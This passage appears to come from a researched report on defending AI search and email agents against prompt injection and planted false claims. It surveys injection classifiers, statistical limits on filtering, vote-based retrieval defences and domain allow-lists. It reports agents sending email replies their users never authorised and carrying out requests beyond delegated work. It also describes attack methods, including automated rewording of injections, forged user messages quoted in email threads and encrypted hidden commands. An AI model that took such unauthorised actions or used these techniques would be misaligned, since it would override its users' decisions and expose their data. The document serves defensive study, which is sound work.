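Classifiers can also miss a command because it sounds harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested Prompt Guard 2, an injection classifier from Meta, on instructions that diverted a model from its task without asking for anything harmful. The larger version scored them near zero on average, both alone (0.001) and inside a document (0.005). Its scores depended mainly on how harmful the request was. A polite command to recommend a password manager would probably get a low score too.

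### Instructions on honest pages

Web pages are full of legitimate instructions, including button labels, recipes, help pages and software manuals. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models distinguish these from injections. They built 38,675 pairs of pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. Most pairs were built around injections that a working browser agent had encountered on live websites.

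The table shows results for 9,175 test pairs in HTML form. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so the detection rates can be calculated from the paper's accuracy and false-positive figures.

| Detector | Injections caught | Honest pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.0% | 1.4% |

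The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, on such pairs. Training penalised wrong classifications, and also penalised the model when it didn't score the attacked page higher than its clean copy by a set margin. Both pages had the same topic, layout and honest instructions, so the model could avoid the second penalty only by responding to the injection. It did less well on pages converted to Markdown, a plainer text format, where it flagged 7.4% of honest pages.

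This is strong evidence that a filter can catch the commands attackers currently use. A separate check can be useful even for a model that recognises injections. Among the 15 models also tested as agents, about 74% of the injections a model followed were ones the same model had flagged when asked to look for them.

But the researchers counted a page as an attack only if it contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Three models each voted twice on every candidate page, and a page needed four of the six votes. CedarPass's article contains no instruction, so it would have failed the vote.

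The selection process also indicates how filters perform when attacks are rare. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added a large sample of pages that matched suspicious patterns. After they removed duplicates, about 1.09 million pages remained, of which 58,036 (5.3%) passed the vote. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct. The vote probably rejected some real injections, but it would have had to reject a great many to raise that fraction much.

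The researchers then let a program reword the injections, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections had worked on at most 4% of tasks. After rewording, they worked on 30.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5 and 95.4% for Kimi K2. Results for a fixed collection of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. These agents had no separate filter, so the figures don't show how many of the reworded injections BrowseSafe-Guard would miss.

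An attacker can also leave out the explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five text detectors on attacks that lure an agent into typing personal details into a form. Three detectors caught more than 90% of cases when the added text contained an explicit instruction, but all five missed all 186 cases when it didn't. BirchPass's registration requirement also aims to get an agent to enter personal details.

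In another test, Liu and colleagues rewrote hostile forum comments so that they kept their purpose but no longer gave explicit instructions. The detection rate of PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, fell from 70% to 36%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 61% for the original comments.)

Combining detectors has limited benefit because their false positives add up. A filter that blocked a comment if any of the five detectors flagged it would wrongly block 2.48% of honest comments. The pages in the test had 6.7 comments on average. If mistakes on different comments were independent, the filter would flag at least one comment on 1 − (1 − 0.0248)⁶·⁷, or about 15.5%, of honest pages. The filter could delete only the flagged comments, but the agent would still lose honest information.

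### Facts that are not in the text

DogwoodPass and CedarPass could both publish the sentence "We passed an independent security audit last spring", even if only one of them had. Better training may help a filter recognise quotations and ordinary instructions, but the filter still can't determine from the page alone whether an auditor visited CedarPass.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same problem for claims of authority. It reports that systems which classify incoming text as attacks or normal content usually miss fully developed attacks. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, and the system often lacks the necessary context.

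The article's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine message about staff restructuring, but it contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system, along with a claim that the assistant had full authorisation to do so. The attack worked half the time in a test where the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails thoroughly. Whether anyone at the company had given this authorisation is something a filter can't determine from the email alone.

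Yu and colleagues accepted this limit and designed SCI-Defense not to check whether claims are true. Honest listings are full of measurements and compatible models, and they thought that judging these without the shopper's query and the product catalogue would penalise honest sellers. They recommend a separate component for checking claims.

### A limit on every filter

A standard result in statistics puts a ceiling on what any filter of this kind can do. Let P be the distribution of malicious texts, meaning how likely each possible text is to appear on a malicious page, and let Q be the same for honest texts. The total variation distance between them is

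TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

where A can be any set of texts. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

A filter blocks some set of texts. If that set is A, then P(A) is the share of malicious pages it catches and Q(A) is its false positive rate. The difference between them can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

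*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) discusses this bound for software that tries to detect AI-written essays, but the bound applies to any two kinds of text. A more powerful model can get closer to the bound but cannot exceed it.

If the distance is 0.2 and a developer accepts a false positive rate of 5%, the filter can catch at most 25% of malicious pages. Among 10,000 pages of which 10 are malicious, it would catch at most 2.5 on average and block about 500 of the other 9,990. At best, roughly one blocked page in 200 would be malicious.

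The filter could catch far fewer than 25% of malicious pages. Suppose the only useful clue is whether a page mentions an audit, and that 60% of malicious pages and 40% of honest ones do. The distance is again 0.2. Blocking every page that mentions an audit would catch 60% of the malicious pages but also block 40% of the honest ones. To bring its false positive rate down to 5%, the filter would have to block only one in eight of the pages that mention an audit, chosen at random. It would then catch 7.5% of the malicious pages.

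The distance of 0.2 is invented, and the true value depends on the attack. BrowseSafe-Guard's detection rate on HTML pages was about 97 percentage points above its false positive rate, so the distance between the attacked and clean pages in that test must have been close to 1, and the bound doesn't prevent a filter from catching such commands. For the sentences planted in Reddit threads, perplexity and similar measures were only slightly better than guessing. That result fits a small distance but doesn't prove it, because a better detector might find other clues. GEO Defender found a strong signal in rewritten pages, but it came from the rewriting and not from falsehood.

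Attackers also partly control the distance, since they choose what to write. If CedarPass copied the style and structure of honest comparison articles, the distance would shrink. If false claims used exactly the same wordings as true ones, in the same proportions, it would be zero. A filter would then block the same percentage of true pages as false ones, which is no better than blocking pages at random.

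A collection of pages can be easier to judge than one page. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance. At a TV of 0.2, that is 25 times some constant. A search company might therefore recognise a large network of fake sites even if it couldn't reliably classify any single page. Copies of one article wouldn't help, though, because they aren't independent samples.

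### Emails that differ in one clause

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that many attacks succeed by misleading an agent about the situation, so separating instructions from data won't stop them. They base this on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. According to the theory, the norms of a setting determine whether someone may pass on information. For example, a clinic may send a patient's test results to their doctor, but usually not to their employer.

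The relevant norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions for sharing it, such as consent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ask the same questions about an AI agent's actions. Before an assistant sends an email, for example, the question about conditions is whether its user authorised the message. An attacker can succeed by deceiving the agent about any of these points, for instance by forging the user's approval.

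To test current defences, the researchers used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of work emails, each pair identical except for one clause. In one example, a finance department reminds an employee called Alex about an expense report. One version claims that company procedure already allows Alex's email assistant to send the confirmation. The other suggests that Alex have the assistant send it. Both versions mention the assistant, so a filter can't tell them apart by that word alone.

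Two of Meta's injection classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the emails that claimed authority from the neutral ones. The older classifier did slightly worse than guessing and the newer one slightly better. Neither had access to what the user had asked the assistant to do.

Two existing classifiers failed this test, but the text may still contain clues. The false claims often use expressions such as "pre-approved" and "pre-cleared", and a classifier trained to notice them might separate the two groups quite well. It would also flag the same sentence from a finance department whose pre-approval procedure was real. The test included no true claims of authority, so it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

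### Replies that nobody had authorised

The researchers also gave the emails to two assistants that could send replies. One used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the other used SecAlign, a version of Llama given extra training to resist injections. In some trials the user had asked for replies, while in others the user wanted only a summary, so the assistant should not have replied.

| User's request | Email | Replies sent by Llama | Replies sent by SecAlign |
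|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent far more unauthorised replies than the model it was based on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training covered only typical injection wording, or assumed that an assistant should never act on outside text. The system message in this test allowed some actions when appropriate, which would conflict with that assumption.

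The false claim of authority raised the rate by only three or four percentage points. Both assistants failed mostly because they replied to emails when the user had asked for a summary. The test compared only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that training against injections generally makes this problem worse.

In another test, the assistants had to summarise emails and report suspicious content. The emails contained 4,300 injections that people wrote for an earlier competition. Neither assistant sent an unauthorised reply. Llama reported 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign 54.6%, so training a model to ignore an attack may also make it less likely to warn the user.

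### A forged message from the user

The original false claims rarely fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6, which replied without authorisation in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then had another copy of the model revise the emails in response to feedback. This copy made up to three series of at most 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios, and succeeded in 96.7% of them.

The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it lower down in the email thread. In one example, Claude recognised the original claim of authority as an injection, but accepted the same permission as the user's own instruction when it appeared in a forged message from the user. The successful emails also worked unchanged on other models, at rates from 63.3% on GPT-5.4 to 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

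A filter that read only the new email couldn't determine whether the quoted message was real. Checking the user's sent mail could settle that immediately.

Two experiments without an attacker also show how much a model's decision depends on information outside the message. In 300 scenarios, a user delegated some work to an agent, and the agent later received a request that went beyond that work. With no record of earlier requests, three models carried out the new request in 30% to 36% of cases. After they saw examples of legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

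The other experiment used 100 email threads that each combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a clear rule that external messages needed approval, the rate on the same threads fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

### The same page in two worlds

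Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use these ideas to argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify an action if it were true, and an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones. Even if the agent gets the basic facts right, an attacker can invent a reason to act, such as an important client who will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

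An appendix gives a short proof of part of this argument. In the proof, the agent has exactly the same information in two possible states of the world, but an action is appropriate in one and serves an attacker in the other. The agent can't tell the states apart, so it must take the action with the same probability, p, in both. Its chance of carrying out the attack in one state is p, and its chance of blocking the legitimate action in the other is 1 − p. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

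The proof also applies to the studio's search. If CedarPass would publish the same page whether or not it passed an audit, a filter that reads only the page must block it equally often in both cases, because the total variation distance between them is zero.

All the paper's experiments with attackers used emails, so applying their results to web pages is an inference. The attackers tried to make an assistant act on a user's behalf, and their false claims were often about what that user had permitted. BirchPass's page is the most similar to these emails, because it could lead an agent to submit the studio's details without permission. CedarPass only needs the agent to repeat a claim. A search agent can also look for other pages about CedarPass, whereas an email assistant may have no second source. The proof covers both emails and web pages, but the success rates measured on emails may not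 apply to web pages.

The proof applies only when the agent has identical information in both cases, so it doesn't rule out every filter. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this condition may not hold in a particular system. Honest product pages rarely contain blatant commands like AlderPass's, so a filter can remove such commands with little risk of losing legitimate text. For an audit claim, the auditor's own list of clients could help the agent tell a true claim from a false one, provided that CedarPass can't alter the list. The researchers mention similar checks, including verifying a sender's identity digitally, consulting external records and asking the user. Each check covers only some claims, and an attacker can look for one that it doesn't cover.

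### Impossibility results for disguised text

Formal proofs show that some kinds of filtering are impossible. The best-known proofs depend on disguise, so they don't settle the question for all text, though their titles can suggest that they do.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that check a model's answers for forbidden content. A user can ask the model to encode its answer, for example by replacing each letter with another, and then decode it. If the filter doesn't have the code, any harmless-looking answer could be an encoded forbidden one, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

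This proof covers the text a model produces, and Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't establish the same result for the text a model reads. For inputs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine from any program's code what the program will do. The theorem matters if a page contains software, but CedarPass's sentence about an audit isn't a program and doesn't need decoding.

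*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about inputs. The paper's attacker starts with a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing randomly between words, then replaces the random numbers behind those choices with an encrypted command. The prompt still reads normally, but a specially built model can recover the numbers from the words, decrypt the command and obey it.

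The encryption uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve however many computers work on it. To get the key, the model must start with a number r and square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2^t) mod n

The number n is the product of two secret primes. The attacker can use the primes to take a shortcut, but nobody else knows a faster way than doing the squarings one after another. If the model has enough time to do them and the filter doesn't, the filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

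Ball and colleagues show that such a model can exist but concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They still see the result as a warning against trusting filters, because attacks that look artificial in theory have sometimes turned up in practice. But AlderPass's command is in plain English, and a filter can read it as easily as the model can. Ball and colleagues also assume in their proof that the filter is much faster than the model, whereas a search company could check pages with a model as powerful as the one that writes the answers.

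*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence which rewrites prompts must let some unsafe ones through if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. The proof excludes systems that can reject an input, so it does not cover a filter that blocks pages.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) do cover plain text in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider how well a system can tell trusted instructions from untrusted content once a model has converted both into the same kind of internal numbers. The lowest possible error rate again depends on the total variation distance, this time between the numbers for the two kinds of text. Their result is about where text came from, so the studio's agent could know for certain that the audit claim came from CedarPass's website and still not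 know whether the audit took place.

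## Comparing sources before answering

A filter that reads only CedarPass's page can't tell whether the audit took place. But a search agent usually retrieves several pages, and could go with the majority if most of them contradict CedarPass. Giving the model all the pages at once doesn't ensure that it will do so, because one page with a command or a confident false claim can change how the model uses the others.

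*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer from each page separately and then combines the answers. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents fetched for the question. The models tested are now old, but the method comes with a mathematical guarantee, and later researchers still compare their systems with it.

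### One page, one vote

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a simple vote:

1. The model reads the question and one page, then chooses an answer or says "I don't know".
2. It repeats this for every page, without seeing the others.
3. A program counts the answers and returns the most common one.

Whatever a malicious page contains, it can change only its own vote. Suppose that six of ten pages support answer A, two support B and two abstain. If an attacker replaces one of the A pages with a B page, A still wins by 5 to 3. If the attacker replaces two, the vote is tied at 4 to 4, so the guarantee covers only one replacement. In general, each replacement can reduce the winner's lead by two votes, so the winner is safe from k replacements if its lead is greater than 2k.

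An attacker who publishes a new page is in a slightly weaker position, because the new page pushes out whichever page ranked last. If the two lowest-ranked pages in the example were the ones that abstained, two new B pages would replace them and A would still win 6 to 4.

Most questions don't come with a list of possible answers, and a program that compares text exactly would count "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different. For these questions, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps a keyword if its count is at least

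min(αn, β)

where n is the number of pages that gave an answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the pages again.

This is looser than a majority vote. In the example, eight pages gave an answer, so the threshold is 1.6, and both A and B pass. The model receives the keywords in alphabetical order without their counts, so its input doesn't show that A had three times as much support.

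### Accuracy with and without an attack

The researchers used ten Google results per question and added one malicious page containing false information. This table shows their results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The first three rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a quality score out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | Ordinary RAG, attacked | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, attacked | RobustRAG, guaranteed |
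|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 79 | Not reported | 78 | Not reported | 69 |
| Short answers, recent news | 61 | 9 | 64 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers, general knowledge | 57 | 33 | 56 | 55 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 42.4 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 46.4 |

For the last column, the researchers worked out every set of keywords that an attacker with one page could produce. They counted a question as safe only if all the resulting answers were correct. So for 34% of the short news questions, no single added page could have made the answer wrong. The attack they tried did much less damage than this worst case, but it wasn't designed to beat RobustRAG. An attacker who knew the method would probably get a result between the two figures.

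RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Reading pages separately also makes it hard to answer questions that need facts from more than one page. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 54% of questions from HotpotQA, a set of such questions, compared with 78% for ordinary RAG.

### Looking for groups and contradictions

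Zhou and colleagues were mainly concerned with attackers whose pages outnumber the honest ones, because a majority vote then picks the false answer. Their system, TrustRAG, first converts each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the embeddings to sort the pages into two groups. Pages that one program wrote for the same question tend to have very similar embeddings. If the pages in a group also share a lot of wording, TrustRAG removes the group.

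In the second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining pages and discards information that seems malicious or irrelevant. It then decides whether to rely on its own knowledge or on the pages.

With one false page among the HotpotQA sources, TrustRAG answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 51% for RobustRAG and 28% for ordinary RAG. TrustRAG's first stage alone reached only 38%, because it detects false pages by their near-copies and a single page has none. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from what the model had learned in training. The model could already answer 57% of the questions without any pages, but its training would not cover an audit of a new password manager.

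Another system, GRADA, reranks pages by their relations to one another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as using these relations to identify weak support. This could catch a lone false page, but several fake pages that agree would support one another. TrustRAG treats very similar pages as suspect, so it might catch them if their wording was close enough. An attacker who made the same false claim in a news article, a forum post and an institutional report could probably get past both systems.

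*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but then uses a second model to decide which answers contradict one another. A program finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the first model reads those pages together and writes the final answer. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

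In the voting example, the program would ignore the abstentions and choose the six A pages. After two replacements, four A pages would tie with four B pages, and the group containing the highest-ranked page would win.

If the second model never makes a mistake and most pages are honest, the largest consistent set contains all the honest pages and no malicious ones. Shen and colleagues also prove that, even if the model makes some mistakes, the chance of including a malicious page becomes very small as the number of pages grows, provided at most a fifth of the pages are malicious. Both results assume that honest answers agree and that malicious answers contradict them.

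### Weighting pages by rank or reputation

Some systems give certain pages more influence than others. According to the survey, a method called RA-RAG weights sources by their credibility. Shen and colleagues weighted pages by search rank in their larger tests, in which the agent retrieved 50 pages. Their program draws 20 samples of two pages each, and each page is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The model answers from each sample, and the program looks for the largest consistent set of answers.

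They report that this version still performed reasonably well when 40% of the pages were malicious, while RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster. But they put the malicious pages at the bottom of the rankings. With the paper's usual weights, the bottom 20 of 50 pages account for only 3.7% of the draws, so about 7% of the samples would contain a malicious page. If an attacker had the top three results, about 47% of the samples would contain one.

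The researchers' own results show the same weakness. Mistral 7B, another small model, answered questions about recent news with 72% accuracy when there was no attack. A command on the lowest-ranked page did not change this, but one on the top page reduced accuracy to 54%. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making high ranks hard to manipulate. This is fair for popular searches, but a search-optimised page is written to rank highly, and it may have little competition on an obscure subject.

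Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used people's feedback in place of rank. Their system, TrustPropRAG, gives every document in a collection a trust score, τ, between 0 and 1. It links documents that come from the same source, support one another or contradict one another. It then looks for scores that keep these penalties low:

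- w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² for two documents that share a source or support one another
- w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² for two documents that contradict one another

Here, w is the system's confidence in the link. Two contradictory documents that both score 0.9 have a penalty of 0.64w, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have no penalty. For documents that people have rated, a third penalty keeps the score close to the rating, so one bad rating also lowers the scores of linked documents. The final ranking weights trust at 0.6 and relevance to the question at 0.4.

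Li and Chen planted false documents for half of their questions and simulated correct ratings for 30% of all documents. Across three question sets and three search methods, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. Accuracy was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than with the best of five other methods, which included ReliabilityRAG and the first stage of TrustRAG.

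The other methods had no ratings, so it is more useful to compare the full system with a version that used the ratings without spreading them through the links. That version answered 36% of questions correctly, against 49% for the full system. Two of the three sets of questions had no information about sources, so the researchers made up source groups in which the documents were either all factual or all false. This made the groups unrealistically informative, since a real site such as Reddit contains both kinds. Without these groups, the system's accuracy was 44%, so the other links still helped.

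TrustPropRAG could also favour a network of fake pages. Documents with many supporting links start with higher scores, and links between documents from the same source count as support. The formula would not lower the fake pages' scores if nobody had rated them or anything linked to them.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) continues the work on provable guarantees by combining information from several small samples of the retrieved texts. In its standard test, one of eight texts is malicious (20%, rounded down to a whole text).

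None of these defences would affect DogwoodPass's rewritten page. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* points out that RobustRAG, TrustRAG and GRADA all rely on malicious text containing falsehoods, commands or an answer chosen by the attacker. DogwoodPass's page is true, so comparing it with other honest pages would give no reason to reject it.

### Long answers

A biography has no single correct answer to vote on, since one page may correctly describe the person's education and another their career. For biographies, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least 40% of the answers, though it never requires more than four answers. With ten answers, a fact mentioned by only three pages is lost.

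Xiang and colleagues also tried voting on each token as the model writes. For every page, the model calculates the probability of each next token, and the program adds these up across pages. A single page can add at most 1 to any token's total. If one token has a clear lead, the program uses it. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would have written without any pages, which no attacker can influence. One version scored 70.6 on the biographies with Llama 2, close to ordinary RAG's 71.8, but its guaranteed score was only 38.8. A stricter version raised the guaranteed score to 41.6 but lowered the normal score to 62.4.

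ReliabilityRAG does better on long answers because the model reads the selected pages in full. These are Shen and colleagues' biography scores for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten pages contained a command:

| System | No attack | Command on top page | Command on last page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

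However, when a page gets into the consistent set, the program keeps all its text, including claims that were never compared with anything. Suppose the studio asks how password managers encrypt data. CedarPass's article could explain this correctly, agree with the other pages, and mention the false audit further down. The program would keep the page, and the model could repeat the audit claim in a long answer.

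### When honest pages disagree

The studio's original question, which password manager to buy, is even less suited to voting. Suppose the agent reads seven honest reviews and three fake ones. The honest reviews split 2, 2, 2 and 1 among four other products. All three fake reviews recommend CedarPass, so it wins the vote with three pages out of ten.

ReliabilityRAG would probably make the same mistake. Shen and colleagues expect a page promoting a different product to contradict the others, but the honest reviews also recommend different products, so they would contradict one another too. The three fake reviews would then be the largest consistent set. An honest majority is therefore not enough for questions of taste or judgement, because the honest pages also have to agree.

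An agent could avoid this by voting on specific claims, such as whether each product supports a certain browser or has passed an audit, and then comparing products on the studio's own criteria. However, it would need enough pages about each claim.

### One author with several votes

Every guarantee so far is based on counting pages, but several pages can come from one author or rest on the same evidence. A seller who can publish one fake review can usually publish three different-looking ones, which Chen and colleagues found more effective than one. Honest pages can share a source too. If six news sites copy one agency's report, they count as six votes, but all six will be wrong if that report is wrong.

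*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested how language models judge a claim when several reports repeat it. Llama 3.2 and phi4 gave the claim more credence when more reports repeated it, even when a note told them that the reports came from the same source. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to such notes only when they gave a reason for doubt. It ignored a false note that the reports were independent, but a note that they shared an origin made it trust several reports less than it would have trusted one. A false note about a shared origin could presumably make it distrust honest reports.

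The paper also tested a check that removes copies before the model judges the claim. The check treats a report as a copy if it adds no new names or quotations. Without this check, the judging model accepted 67% of false claims that reworded copies supported. The rate fell to 14% when the check was used on real articles. In simulations, it fell to 20% when the missed copies were concentrated in a few cases and 41% when they were spread at random.

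Random misses do so much harm because one missed copy is enough to create an apparent second source. If the check caught each copy 90% of the time, it would catch all nine copies of one report only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the time. In the other 61% of cases, the report would appear to have at least two sources.

The check is good at detecting text that a language model has reworded, but it detected only 17% of real articles that shared a source with another article. An attacker can also evade it by inventing a new quotation for each page. Removing copies also lowered the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted by 10 percentage points, because repetition had been increasing its acceptance of true claims as well as false ones.

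### What a test of independence would examine

A proper test would check where each page got its evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) contains a prompt that has a judging model do this for finished answers. The model must trace each cited source to its "evidence root", the original source of its support for the main claim. Sources with the same root count once, and the answer passes if its sources have at least two different roots.

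This could catch a citation chain, where every page relies on one forged study. It would be less useful against three fake pages that each describe a different invented test, because they appear to have three separate original sources. The judging model receives only the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, so it struggles as an input filter does when a page contains false claims about its evidence.

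Some of the evidence it would need lies outside the text:

| Evidence | What it could show | How far systems have got |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One company runs several review sites | Li and Chen grouped some pages by web address, which would miss one owner with several sites |
| Publication dates | Several pages followed one report within hours | *Copies Are Not Confirmations* suggests using them |
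| Citation paths | Several pages rely on one study | A judging model traces them from the pages' text |
| Agency credits, shared quotations and shared errors | Several articles copied the same source | The copy check looks for new names and quotations |

None of these clues is conclusive. Two newspapers with the same owner may send separate reporters, and honest news sites often publish within an hour of one another. A site's owner may have no connection to the person who wrote the page, especially on forums and blogging platforms. A strict test would lose good evidence by merging independent reports, while a lenient one would count the same author several times.

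The clues would be more useful together. If three review sites had the same owner, appeared in the same week and repeated the same wrong price for CedarPass, an agent could reasonably count them as one source. None of the systems above looks up who owns a site, so none could make the full comparison.

### Too few pages to vote

There may also be too few pages for a meaningful vote. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 80% of answers from AI search engines linked to fewer than ten different pages. The engines may have read more pages than they linked to, but often only some of the pages will address the disputed claim.

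RobustRAG gives much less protection in these cases. For short answers, its keyword threshold is at most 0.2 times the number of pages that gave an answer. If five or fewer pages gave one, the threshold is 1 or less, and a keyword from a single page can reach the final step.

The CedarPass audit is an extreme case because it is a data void. If the agent asks whether the audit took place, nine of its ten pages may not mention it, so the model answers "I don't know" for each of them. The only vote is then a yes from CedarPass's page, which decides the answer. ReliabilityRAG would reach the same result, since no other page contradicts it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that even a person couldn't answer accurately from the pages alone if useful honest pages don't outnumber malicious ones.

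Searching again would help if it found the auditor's list of clients. But a search for CedarPass's audit will mostly return pages that CedarPass or its partners wrote, so the count might become five sources in favour and none against.

A higher threshold would make the agent say it doesn't know, which is safer but would also hide true claims that only one page reports. The agent could instead tell the studio's manager that the only evidence for the audit comes from CedarPass. RobustRAG's keyword method can't do this, because its final step receives the keywords without any record of which pages they came from.

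## Restricting which sites an agent may read

Comparing pages does little to test CedarPass's audit claim when CedarPass is the only source for it. A developer can instead decide in advance which sites the agent may read, using an allow-list or a block-list. A less absolute option is to score each site's reputation on evidence such as its age or past reports of fraud, so that the agent can ignore low-scoring sites or give them less weight. Lists and scores depend mostly on the site, not the wording of a page, so writing a false claim more skilfully doesn't help an attacker get past them.

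### Domain settings in search tools

Developers who use OpenAI's web search tool can specify up to 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones. The documentation's example, a question about how semaglutide is used to treat diabetes, allows only PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the CDC and the FDA. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which should make no difference because none of them is on the allow-list.

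Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of allowed sites or a list of blocked sites, but rejects a request that contains both. According to documentation from the software maker Glitch9, xAI's tool has the same restriction and takes at most five sites. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* has an optional setting for excluding domains when Gemini searches Google. An undated forum reply to Tian_Zhh, in *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, recommends a separate product, Vertex AI Search, for restricting a search to chosen sites.

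A filter can also fail without warning. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, says it silently ignores a list of excluded domains when the search runs through OpenAI. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports that blocked domains still appeared among OpenAI's sources in 13 of 213 tests. Nobody seems to have confirmed the report, but developers can check because OpenAI's tool can return every address it consulted.

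### How an entry matches a page

Anthropic's *Server tools* gives the most detailed matching rules. An entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and a developer can add a path to cover only one section of a site. But paths work only when the agent searches, not when it fetches a page directly. This is how the rules would treat an allow-list with a single entry:

| Entry | Page | Can appear in search results | Agent can fetch it |
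|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | docs.example.com/setup | Yes | Yes |
| docs.example.com | example.com/setup | No | No |
| example.com/blog | example.com/blog/post-1 | Yes | No |
| example.com/blog | example.com/forum | No | No |

The difference between searching and fetching is riskier with a block-list. Blocking example.com/forum removes the forum from the search results but doesn't stop the agent from fetching a forum page.

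An entry can also cover less of a site than it appears to. OpenAI's example lists www.fda.gov, but the FDA keeps its database of approved drugs and their labels on another subdomain, accessdata.fda.gov. Under Anthropic's rules, the entry would exclude that database, which contains the official dosing instructions. OpenAI states in its documentation that its filter includes subdomains but doesn't explain whether an entry for www.fda.gov would also cover accessdata.fda.gov.

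Software should compare domain names from the right-hand end, because that part shows who controls the site. Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* describes a flaw in Anthropic's programming agent, which checked only whether an address started with a trusted name.

### Malicious sites in AI search

In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI search products cited sites that belong on a block-list. They took addresses from three databases of malicious sites, kept those that still worked, and checked by hand that they were harmful. GPT-4o then extracted five keywords from each of 100 sites and turned them into a natural question. The researchers entered both the keywords and the questions into ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok, TextCortex, Doubao and Kimi.

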